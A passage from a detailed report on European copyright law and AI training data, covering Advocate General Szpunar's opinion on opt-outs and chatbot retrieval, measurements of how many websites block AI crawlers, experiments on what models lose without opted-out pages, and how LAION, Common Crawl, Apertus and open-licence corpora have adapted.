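Rightsholders can opt out in machine-readable form. Szpunar names robots.txt as a common way to do this and expressly includes Google-Extended, a name that site owners can list in the file to keep their pages out of Gemini without leaving Google's search results. A sentence in a site's terms of use may also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. Szpunar would like uniform standards and thinks they are coming.

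On terms of use, he is close to both Hamburg courts because he also considers what software can do. But "reliably" sets a high standard, and he applies it to crawlers, which mostly fetch pages without interpreting them. A developer could argue that its crawler contains no language model, and a rightsholder would reply that the developer owns several and could easily connect one. That reply seems fair against OpenAI or Google but less so against a university group with a simple script, and a single legal standard would have to cover both.

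Szpunar refers rightsholders to the AI Act's public summaries to check whether developers respect their opt-outs, but so far the summaries contain little information that would help them do this.

### The three-step test and the critics

An exception can fit the wording of the directive and still fail the three-step test that international treaties set for copyright exceptions. Szpunar goes through each step and concludes that the test does not change the result.

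*Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, a 2025 article on the Hungarian reference, had concluded the opposite. It argues that the mining exception does not fit generative uses, because the results can substitute for the original works and so interfere with how authors normally earn money from them.

The disagreement is about the second step, under which an exception must not conflict with a work's normal exploitation. The competition lawyer Thibault Schrepel reviewed the whole opinion for its statements about markets in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026). According to Schrepel, Szpunar accepts some facts that favour rightsholders, acknowledging that a market for training licences already exists (point 122) and that free training would reduce the income from it (point 135). Against the rightsholders' position, Szpunar writes that copyright does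 not protect anyone against competition as such (point 130) and that licensing works one by one would involve considerable transaction costs (point 137).

Point 130 is the strongest answer to the substitution argument. A novelist has never been able to stop another writer from learning from her books and then outselling her. A possible reply in the article's defence is that no human competitor needs to copy the whole library first, and that copyright controls this copying. Point 137 is convincing for a crawl of 40 million sites, but much less so for a record company with one address and a large catalogue.

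The licensing market is hard for either side to use as evidence. Lost licence fees may indicate harm to normal exploitation, but developers pay for licences only where they believe the law requires them or where they want something the open web doesn't offer. A court that cited the market as proof that training needs a licence would therefore be reasoning partly in a circle. The opt-out reduces this circularity, since a rightsholder who reserves the right can sell a licence.

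There is little evidence of actual harm, and most of it comes from one side. IFRRO, an international federation of organisations that license copying for authors and publishers, surveyed its members for a report it produced with Rosati. Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026) reports that over nine in ten respondents agreed that generative AI had already reduced their earnings. These are the opinions of organisations with an interest in the answer, and they do not separate losses caused by training from losses caused by chatbots that answer questions with retrieved pages.

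Schrepel's main criticism also concerns evidence. He and a second reader, working separately, found that 34 of the opinion's points contain claims about the market, and that 18 of these cite no source. The others cite legal writing, American court rulings, studies, news reports and company blogs, but the only measurement of traffic, prices or substitution they cite is a disputed statistic from a marketing site. Schrepel acknowledges that a missing source doesn't make a premise wrong, and that several of the unsourced premises are standard.

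The criticism weakens some parts of the opinion more than others. Traffic data would not change whether training is an "automated analytical technique", because that is a question about the meaning of words. But whether training without payment unreasonably harms publishers is partly a question of fact, which is a further reason for the Court not to decide the training questions until it gets a case in which the parties have argued about evidence.

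Szpunar cites Rosati's publications three times. Rosati has her own doubts about the exception, but she does not criticize his view of it in the university's article. She only points out that he advises the Court not to answer the training questions, and warns against drawing overly broad conclusions from the opinion. Her warning is also useful to companies that may be tempted to treat the opinion as permission to train.

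### The ruling he proposes on retrieval

Szpunar wants the Court to answer the questions about Gemini's responses. His proposal on those questions concerns only retrieval (fetching articles to respond to a user's prompt) and is separate from what he writes about training.

This is an online use of the article, so the press publishers' right applies. But the right protects only the form in which a publisher presents the news. The facts are free, because lawmakers wanted to protect the investment in an article and not to give anyone a monopoly on the event. On this basis Szpunar proposes that a chatbot provider can infringe the right of reproduction in either of two situations:

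- The chatbot got the article unlawfully, in particular by getting around a paywall or an effective technical measure against scraping.
- The answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

At points 210 to 216 he adds that the provider also makes an article available to the public if the article's expression is systematically recognisable, to the same degree, in answers to related questions. The provider is responsible if such uses are part of its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to prevent them credibly and effectively.

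Szpunar's opinion is only partly bad news for Google, though Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented it as a setback. He rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone have implicitly agreed to this use. But he also considers that Google seems to have put appropriate measures in place, and he doubts that the dolphin summary infringes anything, as Rijo reports. The summary mentions a swimming pool that isn't in the article, so it can hardly be said to reuse the article's expression.

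Like Szpunar, Mezei and colleagues wanted the Court to take the two questions about answers together and to distinguish carefully between the technologies involved. But they proposed nothing comparable to his substitution test, and they asked the Court to stay within the limits of the press publishers' right and avoid broad conclusions from an uncertain factual record. By that standard, the substitution test is rather bold. It depends on whether a reader still needs the original, so a bare summary of the facts would be a substitute for someone who only wants to know who plans to bring dolphins to the lake. Szpunar avoids this result by also requiring recognisable expression, so courts would have to apply both parts of the test.

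He believes his solution is fair to publishers. They can block scraping by technical means and sue over answers that are too close to their text. At point 235, he concludes that this leaves them "in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need the press to answer questions about the news.

Schrepel disputes this more than anything else in the opinion. He argues that publishers are in a weak bargaining position because they can't walk away. His best evidence comes from Szpunar, who notes at point 227 that Google's bots collect pages both for search and for its chatbot, and that blocking them may affect how a site appears in search results. A publisher that blocks them risks losing most of its readers, while a chatbot can use another newspaper instead. Five competition authorities have examined dealings between publishers and AI or search companies since 2020. According to Schrepel,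 none of them found that publishers can bargain as Szpunar assumes, and the opinion cites none of them.

He is right about publishers that block Google's crawler entirely. His argument is weaker for those that block only Google-Extended, which doesn't affect their search results. But even they can probably hold out for a good price only if they have exclusive stories or negotiate together.

Szpunar's proposal on retrieval has one indirect effect on corpus builders. He treats paywalls and effective blocks against scraping as limits on lawful access, for both retrieval and training. Someone who gets past such a barrier to collect pages could not rely on the general exception, even if the site has no valid opt-out.

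### Where the rulings agree and differ

The table compares the decisions on the four points that matter most when assembling a corpus. Szpunar's column gives his advice, which is not binding.

| Point | Hamburg: LAION | Amsterdam: HowardsHome | Munich: OpenAI | Szpunar: Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling a dataset | Permitted under the research exception and, on appeal, the general exception | Not about AI; scraping for media monitoring | Covered in principle by the general exception | Involves copying; permitted as a rule |
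| Training | Not decided | Not at issue | Covered in principle, as far as the copies serve analysis | Involves copying; permitted as a rule |
| The trained model | Not decided | Not at issue | A copy of any text it has memorised, outside the exception | Discussed separately; not part of the proposed ruling |
| Valid opt-out | Software must have been able to interpret it at the time; terms of use failed for 2021 | A robots.txt file that names other crawlers is not enough | Made no difference to memorised lyrics | Robots.txt, Google-Extended, or terms of use that current crawlers reliably understand |

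No court in the table has held that collecting web pages for AI training falls outside the general exception in principle. The German judges and Szpunar give different reasons for concluding that the exception covers it, so this is a fairly safe assumption for a company that respects opt-outs and avoids pirated material. The main legal risk left for such a company is memorisation, and so far the Munich court is the only one in the EU to have ruled on it.

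The law on opt-outs is less settled than the table's last row might suggest. A site owner who blocks every crawler in robots.txt is in a strong legal position. Relying on terms of use is less certain. A German appeal court ruled against it for copying done in 2021, but Szpunar tentatively supports it for copying done now, and France's 2022 decree expressly recognises such terms. A dataset builder who wants to follow one rule across Europe therefore has to read each site's terms of use.

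The Court of Justice is deliberating and has not announced a date for its judgment. It may well follow Szpunar and say nothing about training. Hungarian courts have since referred two more cases on generative AI and copyright, *Manchester United Fanatics Klub* (C-806/26) and *Mobilguru* (C-829/26), so the Court will have other opportunities to address it.

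## 2023 to 2026: how much web data opt-outs remove and what models lose

German judges and Advocate General Szpunar agree that a company may generally train on web pages whose owners have not opted out. How much opt-outs restrict developers depends on how many owners use them and how much worse models perform without those pages. Researchers have counted opt-outs many times since 2023, but far fewer have tested their effect on model performance, and the main experiment used small models.

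### The audit of 2024

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three widely used corpora derived from Common Crawl. They took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each corpus, about 3,950 after removing overlaps, and a random 10,000 of the 10.1 million domains found in all three. They used the Internet Archive's old copies to reconstruct each site's robots.txt file and terms of use for each month from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a domain's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt file fully blocked at least one of the crawlers run by five AI developers, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

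The share of all tokens in the three corpora that came from such domains rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in one year.

Opt-outs remove a much smaller share of the whole corpus than of the largest sources because big sites block crawlers much more often than small ones but supply only part of the text. Half of the largest sources were news sites or periodicals, which have articles to sell and staff who can edit a robots.txt file. In the random sample, 71% of domains belonged to organisations or individuals, and only 3.4% of domains blocked an AI crawler. If the largest sources held a tenth of a corpus and blocked a quarter of their text, while the rest blocked 3.4%, the total loss would be 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 3.4%, or about 5.6%. A developer who only needs a lot of English text would hardly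 notice this loss, but one who wants recent journalism would, because nearly 45% of the news tokens among the largest sources were blocked.

Totals that count a domain as restricted when it blocks any one crawler overstate what a single company loses. OpenAI's crawlers were blocked for 25.9% of the tokens in C4's largest sources, compared with 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta's. A start-up whose crawler wasn't named in any robots.txt file could have obeyed all of them and still collected nearly all of the data.

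Terms of use restricted far more text, between 45% and 55% of all tokens. This category includes bans on commercial use or on building competing services, so it is much broader than a refusal of AI training. The percentage is best read as an upper limit on what developers could lose if courts accept terms of use as valid opt-outs.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt files would restrict another 2% to 4% of all tokens by April 2025, which seems to have been about right. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) found that 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational English web pages, came from sites that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025.

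The increase had already slowed among the most popular sites. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) followed about 40,000 of them from October 2022 to October 2024 in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. The share of the very largest sites that blocked AI crawlers levelled off at 12% to 14%, and 484 sites removed their blocks on OpenAI's GPTBot, many after their owners signed licensing deals with the company. A robots.txt file without a block may therefore mean that a developer has paid for access. Some publishers may also have found that blocking loses them readers. According to a Rutgers and Wharton study cited by the marketing trade site PPC Land (2026), news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

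More recent counts differ mainly in what they cover. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used the million most visited sites worldwide (*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, 2025). The developers of the Swiss Apertus models counted the text they had to remove from their training data (*Apertus*, 2025). Lawenda checked every domain that Common Crawl recorded over three months under the national endings of Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany (*Who sets the consent signal?*, 2026).

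| Source | What it counted | Date | Share opted out |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Million most visited sites, blocking GPTBot | September 2025 | 10.6% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Thousand most visited sites, blocking GPTBot | September 2025 | 25.2% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 3,668 news outlets, blocking GPTBot | September 2025 | 34.2% |
| IPTC | About 500 news publishers, blocking GPTBot | November 2026 | 38.1% |
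| *Apertus* | Tokens in an English web corpus | 2025 | about 8% |
| *Apertus* | Tokens in a multilingual web corpus | 2025 | about 4% |
| Lawenda | 3.4 million sites in five countries, any AI opt-out | October 2026 | 1.3% |

News publishers tend to block many crawlers or none. IPTC found that 51% block none of the 63 crawlers it tracks and 24% block more than 20.

In the Apertus corpora, the multilingual losses were mainly in European languages with a lot of web text. How a project treats sites whose robots.txt files it does not have can matter more than how many sites refuse. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which added image data, reports that removing known refusals cut about 2% of MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with images. Keeping only domains whose robots.txt files the team already had would have cut about 96%.

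Opt-outs may also change which news a model is trained on. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55% of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with under 4% of those rated low. Lawenda cites a similar result from *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025), in which 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites.

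It is less certain that blocking has already made corpora worse. Between a 2020 and a 2025 release of FineWeb, an English corpus made from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. But Common Crawl takes a different sample of the web each time, so comparing two releases can't show how much of the change is due to blocking. Over a longer period, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb text that a classifier rated as educational rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

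### Who opts out on European websites

Lawenda's opt-out rates range from 0.70% of sites in Germany to 3.82% in Czechia. Most of that difference comes from Shoptet, an e-commerce platform popular in Czechia and Slovakia, which writes its customers' robots.txt files and by default includes a line refusing AI training. Without that line, the Czech rate would be 0.84%.

Shopkeepers rarely change their sites' settings for refusing AI crawlers. On platforms that refuse crawlers by default, 60% to 95% of sites refuse them, compared with at most 2.1% on platforms where owners have to switch the refusal on. The figure was 0.19% on Squarespace, a website builder where the setting is optional. Artists switch it on more often, including 17% of the Squarespace users in Liu and colleagues' sample. Even so, 59% of the 203 artists they surveyed had never heard of robots.txt, and over three quarters of the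 artists' websites they checked were on one of eight hosting services, most of which don't let users edit the file. The lack of an opt-out on a small site is therefore poor evidence that its owner agrees to training.

Lists taken from Common Crawl also undercount opt-outs, since sites that block Common Crawl's crawler rarely get onto them. To measure this, Lawenda drew 10,000 random domains from the Slovak registry, which publishes all its names. Among the sites that responded, 4.3% had opted out, compared with 2.9% on the Common Crawl list, so the list understated the opt-out rate by about a third. The other four registries don't publish their names, so the error for their domains is unknown.

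Some refusals aren't recorded in any file, so surveys of robots.txt files miss them. For example, PPC Land reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for over 20% of web domains, now blocks training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements, for domains that joined after 15 September 2026.

Fewer than 0.1% of sites in each country explicitly refused mining or AI training in their terms of use. The 45% to 55% in the 2024 audit is compatible with this, because the audit counted tokens instead of sites, gave large publishers more weight and included many other kinds of restriction. For a dataset builder in Europe, reading every site's terms would be a lot of work and would probably remove few additional sites.

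### Training with and without the opted-out pages

Fan and colleagues proposed the data compliance gap as a measure of what a model loses. On any test, the gap is the score of a model trained on everything minus the score of an otherwise identical model trained only on permitted pages. If the first model gets 60% right and the second 57%, the gap is 3 points.

Researchers made a permitted version of FineWeb-Edu by removing every document from pages that were closed to AI crawlers in January 2025, including copies collected earlier. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. For a third model, they also excluded 1,158 news publishers to simulate a general opt-out by the press.

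| Test, % correct | Everything | Permitted pages | Permitted pages, no news |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of ten general tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |

On general knowledge, the model trained only on permitted pages and the model trained on everything scored about the same. The first model's slight lead comes entirely from Winogrande. Without that test, the model trained on everything leads by 0.3 points, which is also too little to mean much. Some of the tests could hardly have detected a loss. CommonsenseQA, for example, offers five answers to each question, so a score of 20% is no better than guessing.

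The model trained on permitted pages did noticeably worse on factual questions based on tables and lists, and on those containing false statements written to mislead. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and medical sites supply much of the structured text, and that training on newspapers helps a model handle false statements. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that removing the remaining newspapers barely changed anything.

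To test the effect on specialist fields, researchers continued training a model built on permitted pages, adding back blocked pages from one field at a time. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, adding blocked medical sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, from 61.4% to 63.0%. The score on a test of health and science facts rose from 44.5% to 46.9%. Blocked news and mathematics sites made no consistent difference. But the medical sites contained about 10 billion tokens and the news sites about 1 billion, so the medical result may partly reflect the amount of text. In a shorter run, the medical pages did not raise the PubMedQA score.

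Republication probably explains much of why so little is lost. Fan and colleagues searched both corpora for runs of 50 words or word pieces that also appear in New York Times articles. They found such runs in 0.354% of documents in the full corpus and 0.267% of those in the permitted corpus, where they remained mostly because other sites had reposted the articles. A newspaper that blocks crawlers thus removes perhaps a quarter of these overlaps. This helps developers, but it also supports photographers' point that robots.txt protects only the copies on one's own site.

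Honouring opt-outs reduced memorisation slightly. When prompted with the beginning of a New York Times article, the model trained on permitted pages reproduced passages 8% shorter on average. It also retained slightly less of the information in the articles. A developer might want less memorisation after the Munich ruling on song lyrics, but this reduction is far too small to rely on.

### Larger models and smaller languages

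The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of having less text. The permitted corpus held 4.5 trillion tokens, and the models trained from scratch used 100 billion, so none of them ran short. An 8% cut would more directly affect a large developer that wants to use every available page.

Model size could also matter because larger models retain more of their training data. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have been too small to learn much of the specialist material, and that they couldn't test mathematical reasoning properly. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a much larger model.

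*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained on raw Common Crawl text with models trained on versions that had gone through the usual quality filters. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with enough parameters and training did better on raw text, and larger models reached that point earlier. Opt-outs remove a different kind of page than quality filters do, but if large models can benefit even from text that looks like junk, losing medical journals may well reduce their performance more than it does a small model's.

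For smaller languages, the closest evidence comes from Norway, where the government wanted a basis for compensating authors. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each for *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024). Only some were trained on books and newspapers controlled by publishers, which the National Library held or obtained by agreement. Across 28 tasks, adding books and newspapers together tended to improve the models, but adding fiction seemed to make them worse.

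These were mostly digitised books and newspapers, not web pages whose owners had opted out, so the result is not a compliance gap in Fan and colleagues' sense. The larger corpus also contained more text in other languages, to keep the proportions constant. But the Norwegian models were trained on two or three passes over their corpora, while the English models were trained on less than one pass over theirs. When a language has so little text, it is harder to replace a withdrawn publisher's text with text from other websites. I expect opt-outs to harm models more in Slovak or Norwegian than in English, though nobody has measured this directly.

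### Whether crawlers obey robots.txt

An opt-out removes data only if crawlers respect it. Liu and colleagues set up websites with robots.txt files and recorded which crawlers visited. Seven major crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, obeyed the files, but Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, did not. Most crawlers that third-party assistant apps use to look up pages never fetched robots.txt.

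Server logs can also make a crawler look less compliant than it is. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite earlier work that found only moderate compliance among AI bots and traced some of the violations to impostors using another crawler's name.

Compliance looks worse among AI bots that fetch pages for a chatbot's users. TollBit, a company that sells bot monitoring and content licensing, found in the first half of 2026 that about 15% of these bots reached forbidden addresses on European sites. According to PPC Land, ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt. TollBit counts every such request as a violation, but OpenAI warns in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply when a user asked for the page. A low count also doesn't prove that a bot complies, because a bot that few sites have named has few rules to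 break.

These visits are not for training, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on its users' chats, text from a page that blocked GPTBot could still enter the training data through an answer that quoted it.

A crawler that obeys every opt-out does not remove pages already collected. In a sample of popular sites, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that now block Common Crawl from those pages. Whether a developer removes these older copies affects the corpus more than whether its crawler now obeys opt-outs.

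### How much of this is due to European law

The timing suggests that European law did not start the rise in opt-outs. Germany's general exception, with its opt-out, took effect in June 2021, but two years later only about 1% of tokens in the big corpora were restricted. Opt-outs began to rise sharply after August 2023, when OpenAI published the name of its crawler and told site owners how to block it.

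Liu and colleagues saw a second, smaller rise after August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force. They are right to call this a correlation, because they studied popular sites from all over the world and had no comparison group outside the law's reach. The Act's copyright duties also did not apply until a year later.

Comparisons between regions and countries don't show a strong European effect either. TollBit found that 9% of European sites blocked Anthropic's page-fetching bot, against 26% in North America. Within the EU, Czech law requires opt-outs for online content to be machine-readable and Slovak law doesn't specify a form, yet the two countries have similar opt-out rates because their shops use the same platform. In Lawenda's statistical model, platforms account for 84% to 90% of the difference between these countries and Germany. Lawenda notes that five countries are too few to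 separate the effect of national law from other factors.

Shoptet's refusal shows how easily a study could misjudge the AI Act's effect. Between mid-August and mid-September 2026, just after the AI Office gained its power to fine, the refusal appeared on most of the shops Lawenda sampled. Anyone comparing July with October would probably see Czech opt-outs multiply and might credit the Act. The data show only that one company changed a default, though it may have had the law in mind.

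The counts also don't match what the law recognises as an opt-out. Most surveys count a site that blocks only GPTBot as a refusal, but under the Amsterdam ruling it may not have reserved its rights against other crawlers. A site might also block every bot only to save server costs. Fan and colleagues removed such sites, while Liu and colleagues and Lawenda did not count them. However, Lawenda reports that in a dispute over a search engine, appeal judges in Budapest accepted robots.txt as a valid machine-readable way to object.

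A platform's default opt-out raises another difficulty because the directive requires the rightsholder to make the reservation. The Hamburg appeal court attributed the picture agency's notice to the photographer because the two had a contract. It is unclear whether the same reasoning covers a shopkeeper who has never seen the platform's setting. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing in the LAION case for 3 September 2026 and had not ruled by October.

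European law may affect whether developers honour opt-outs more than it affects how many site owners post them. To measure that, researchers would need to compare what companies trained on before and after August 2025, but the public summaries so far aren't detailed enough.

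## 2022 to 2026: how dataset builders have adapted

Non-profits and university groups document their training data much more fully than large AI companies do, including which pages they removed and how well models performed without those pages.

### Links instead of pictures

LAION, the German non-profit that the photographer Robert Kneschke sued in Hamburg, released LAION-5B in 2022. LAION emphasises that its datasets contain only links to images. It therefore never published Kneschke's picture, and it can delete an entry to stop later users from downloading a picture. Users who downloaded a picture before its entry was deleted still have their copies.

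Another weakness of a list of links is that whoever controls a web address can replace the picture there. In early 2023 LAION computed a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, for every original image so users could detect replacements. The hashes gained a more urgent use on 19 December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to confirmed or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and urged anyone with a copy to delete or clean it.

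Child protection organisations in Britain and Canada then gave LAION over 16 million hashes of known illegal images and web addresses. LAION compared these hashes, and others from Thiel, with its own list, so nobody had to open a link. It found 2,236 matches, many of them probably dead links, and removed them all. On 30 August 2024, it released the cleaned dataset as Re-LAION-5B, with 5.53 billion pairs of links and captions (LAION, 2024). Owners of old copies can delete every entry that is missing from the new version. Tens of millions of entries are missing, most of them harmless, so the comparison does not reveal which links were illegal.

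Users of Re-LAION-5B must state their affiliation and agree to use possibly explicit material for research. But LAION acknowledges that companies often train on open datasets like its own. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* names the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney among the users of LAION's index. The Hamburg judges considered why LAION had copied the picture, not who used the table afterwards. A company that downloads the pictures still needs its own permission.

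### Removal requests to Common Crawl

Common Crawl can't follow LAION's example as easily, because its archive contains the pages themselves. According to Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), nobody can edit the archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides their addresses from its public search tools.

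In November 2025 Alex Reisner of The Atlantic published an investigation, summarised by PPC Land, into how Common Crawl handled publishers' removal requests. The Danish Rights Alliance had asked Common Crawl in July 2024 to remove its members' articles, and in December Common Crawl's lawyer replied that about 50% had been removed. Yet the storage system's logs recorded no change to any content file since 2016. Common Crawl's search tool also reported "no captures" for the New York Times in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained its articles. At least one publisher concluded from the tool that its pages had been removed.

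Common Crawl denies lying to publishers and says it never claimed that removal was complete. It says the search results reflect how it builds its indexes, not what it stores. That explains the empty results but not the lawyer's percentage, since it is unclear what partial removal means for files that nobody can edit. Rich Skrenta, who runs Common Crawl, did not tell Reisner where the figures came from.

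Common Crawl has a good reason not to edit old files, because researchers who cite a particular release need others to be able to download the same pages. It could instead withdraw a release and publish a corrected one under a new name, as LAION did, but this would be expensive with petabytes of files and more than 100 releases.

In September 2025 Common Crawl began publishing every legal opt-out request it had received, explaining that many of its users did not know about them (Common Crawl, 2025). Tobitt (2026) reports that the list includes the BBC, the Guardian and Le Monde, and that a single entry from the News/Media Alliance, a US trade association, covers more than 900 news sites. According to MediaPost, the Alliance still accuses Common Crawl of failing to remove content it had already taken. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, which represents large US publishers, demanded that Common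 Crawl stop scraping its members' protected content and delete what it had. Common Crawl has continued to crawl, and its September 2026 release contains 2.17 billion pages.

A European dataset builder can easily use the list as a filter, but its legal effect is less certain. A letter to Common Crawl does not meet Germany's requirement for a machine-readable notice on a website, but it might count in France, where rightsholders can opt out by any means. A developer who ignores a published list would also find it hard to claim not to have known about the opt-outs.

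Reisner's investigation also raises the question of lawful access. Some news sites send the whole article to every visitor, then run code in the browser that hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code, so it saves the full text. Reisner considers this a way around the paywall, while Common Crawl says it does not go behind paywalls at all. They may be describing the same behaviour. No EU court has decided whether a paywall is an effective barrier if it works only when the visitor's software runs its code. Until one does, a developer can't assume that every article in Common Crawl's archive was lawfully accessible.

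### Applying new refusals to old crawls

The Swiss universities behind the Apertus language models took more account of site owners' later decisions. They started from FineWeb and FineWeb2 and filtered them in January 2025 as follows:

1. Rank web domains by the amount of text they supplied, and take the top million for English and the top million for other languages.
2. Download each domain's current robots.txt file.
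3. Check whether the file blocks any of 11 AI crawlers, or all crawlers.
4. If it does, delete the domain's text from every crawl since 2013.

If a newspaper first blocked GPTBot in 2023, the filter also removed its articles from 2014. The filter reduced the main English corpus from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens and the multilingual one from 47 to 45 trillion. It did not check domains ranked below the top million or those whose robots.txt file was unavailable, so their pages stayed in.

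This goes further than the Amsterdam court's ruling on robots.txt requires, because a block on one company's crawler counts as a refusal to everyone. But it does less than a cautious lawyer might want, because it ignores terms of use, notices inside files, and blocks that owners added after January 2025. It can also wrongly treat a site as open to every crawler when the site unblocked OpenAI's crawler under a paid licence.

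The Apertus team also tried to prevent memorisation by leaving about 2% of the tokens out of the calculation of the model's errors during training. The software chose each token to leave out based on the 50 tokens before it, so every exact copy of a passage had the same gaps. The model therefore never learned those words from that passage, and tended to depart from the original when it reached them. The team tested this by putting passages from old books into the training data up to 128 times, and *Apertus* reports that the method prevented verbatim recall even at 128 repetitions. This addresses the problem in the Munich ruling on song lyrics more directly than honouring opt-outs does, although a song on hundreds of websites may appear in many slightly different versions, each with different gaps.

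Privacy filtering was simpler. Programs replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, but left people's names in the text.

The team trained two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The table gives average test scores, in percent, for models before any chatbot training. EuroLLM is an EU-funded open model.

| Model | General language | Factual knowledge |
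|---|---:|---:|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 62.8 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 |

The smaller Apertus model matches or beats Meta's Llama of the same size, but the larger one is almost 8 points behind on factual knowledge. Opt-outs alone can't easily explain the difference, since the team applied the same filter to both models. Larger models may lose more when good sources disappear, a possibility that the experiments on data loss did not rule out. But the team also writes that it had no time to work out how to set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment during training, for a model that large. The comparison shows that a model trained without opted-out pages can be competitive, but it doesn't measure how much excluding those pages affected performance.

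### Text that anyone may copy

Other groups avoid most opt-out questions by using only works whose copyright has expired or whose owners allow anyone to copy them. Papers on the two largest such corpora appeared in June 2025. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection that the French company Pleias built with support from a French state project under the culture ministry. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents a corpus built by an international group.

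| | Common Corpus | Common Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 trillion tokens | 8 terabytes |
| Languages | At least 10 billion tokens in each of nine languages | Mostly English |
| Main sources | Old books and newspapers, government and legal documents, research papers, code | Research papers, code, US patents and government documents, old books, forums |
| Web text | Wikipedia, a question-and-answer forum, video transcripts | Similar, plus openly licensed pages from 52 Common Crawl releases |
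| Main gap | Ordinary web pages | Blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports |

Common Corpus overlaps with under 2% of the pages from the thousand largest domains in FineWeb, a normal web corpus, so it is a useful addition to web data but a poor replacement. Much of it comes from scans of old print, which software often misreads, so Pleias trained models to find and correct the errors.

Kandpal and colleagues warn of "license laundering", in which someone republishes a protected work under an open licence they had no right to grant. For their web pages, they searched for Creative Commons notices and then checked the thousand largest domains by hand, because a notice on a blog may apply only to one photo. They rejected the research-paper catalogue OpenAlex and a ready-made collection of YouTube transcripts because they didn't trust the licence information. Common Corpus uses both sources. The licence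 information may be correct for most of those documents, but a company that wants legal certainty should check both collections again.

Copyright also expires at different times in different countries. The Common Pile includes books published before 1929 because they are free to copy in the United States. EU copyright generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death. A British novel from 1925 whose author died in 1960 is therefore protected in the EU until the end of 2030, and downloading the corpus to a server in Paris could infringe the novel's copyright.

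To test the quality of the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues trained small models on equal amounts of data from several corpora. The model trained on the Common Pile did better than those trained on other openly licensed collections. The model trained on FineWeb, which is made of ordinary web pages, did best on most tests, but the Common Pile model beat it on school and university subjects and on science. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. It beat models of the same size and training budget, such as the first Llama, on over half the tests. It was strong in programming and weak in everyday common sense, which fits the Common Pile's lack of blogs and hobby sites.

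The bigger limitation is quantity. For a second model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, the group had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. The model was competitive with others trained on the same computing budget, but Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. Langlais and colleagues say that Common Corpus is large enough only for small models. Their model with 1.2 billion parameters almost equalled Google's Gemma 3 1B on grammar in many languages, but it got 53% and 54% right on two tests of story and cause-and-effect understanding, where guessing would give 50%.

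### Licences, locations and delays

Companies that want more text can license it from publishers. OpenAI announced a licence with the German publisher Axel Springer in December 2023, and others with Le Monde and Spain's Prisa in March 2024. According to the announcements, the licences cover both training and the use of news in ChatGPT's answers. The announcements did not include prices, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money was for training.

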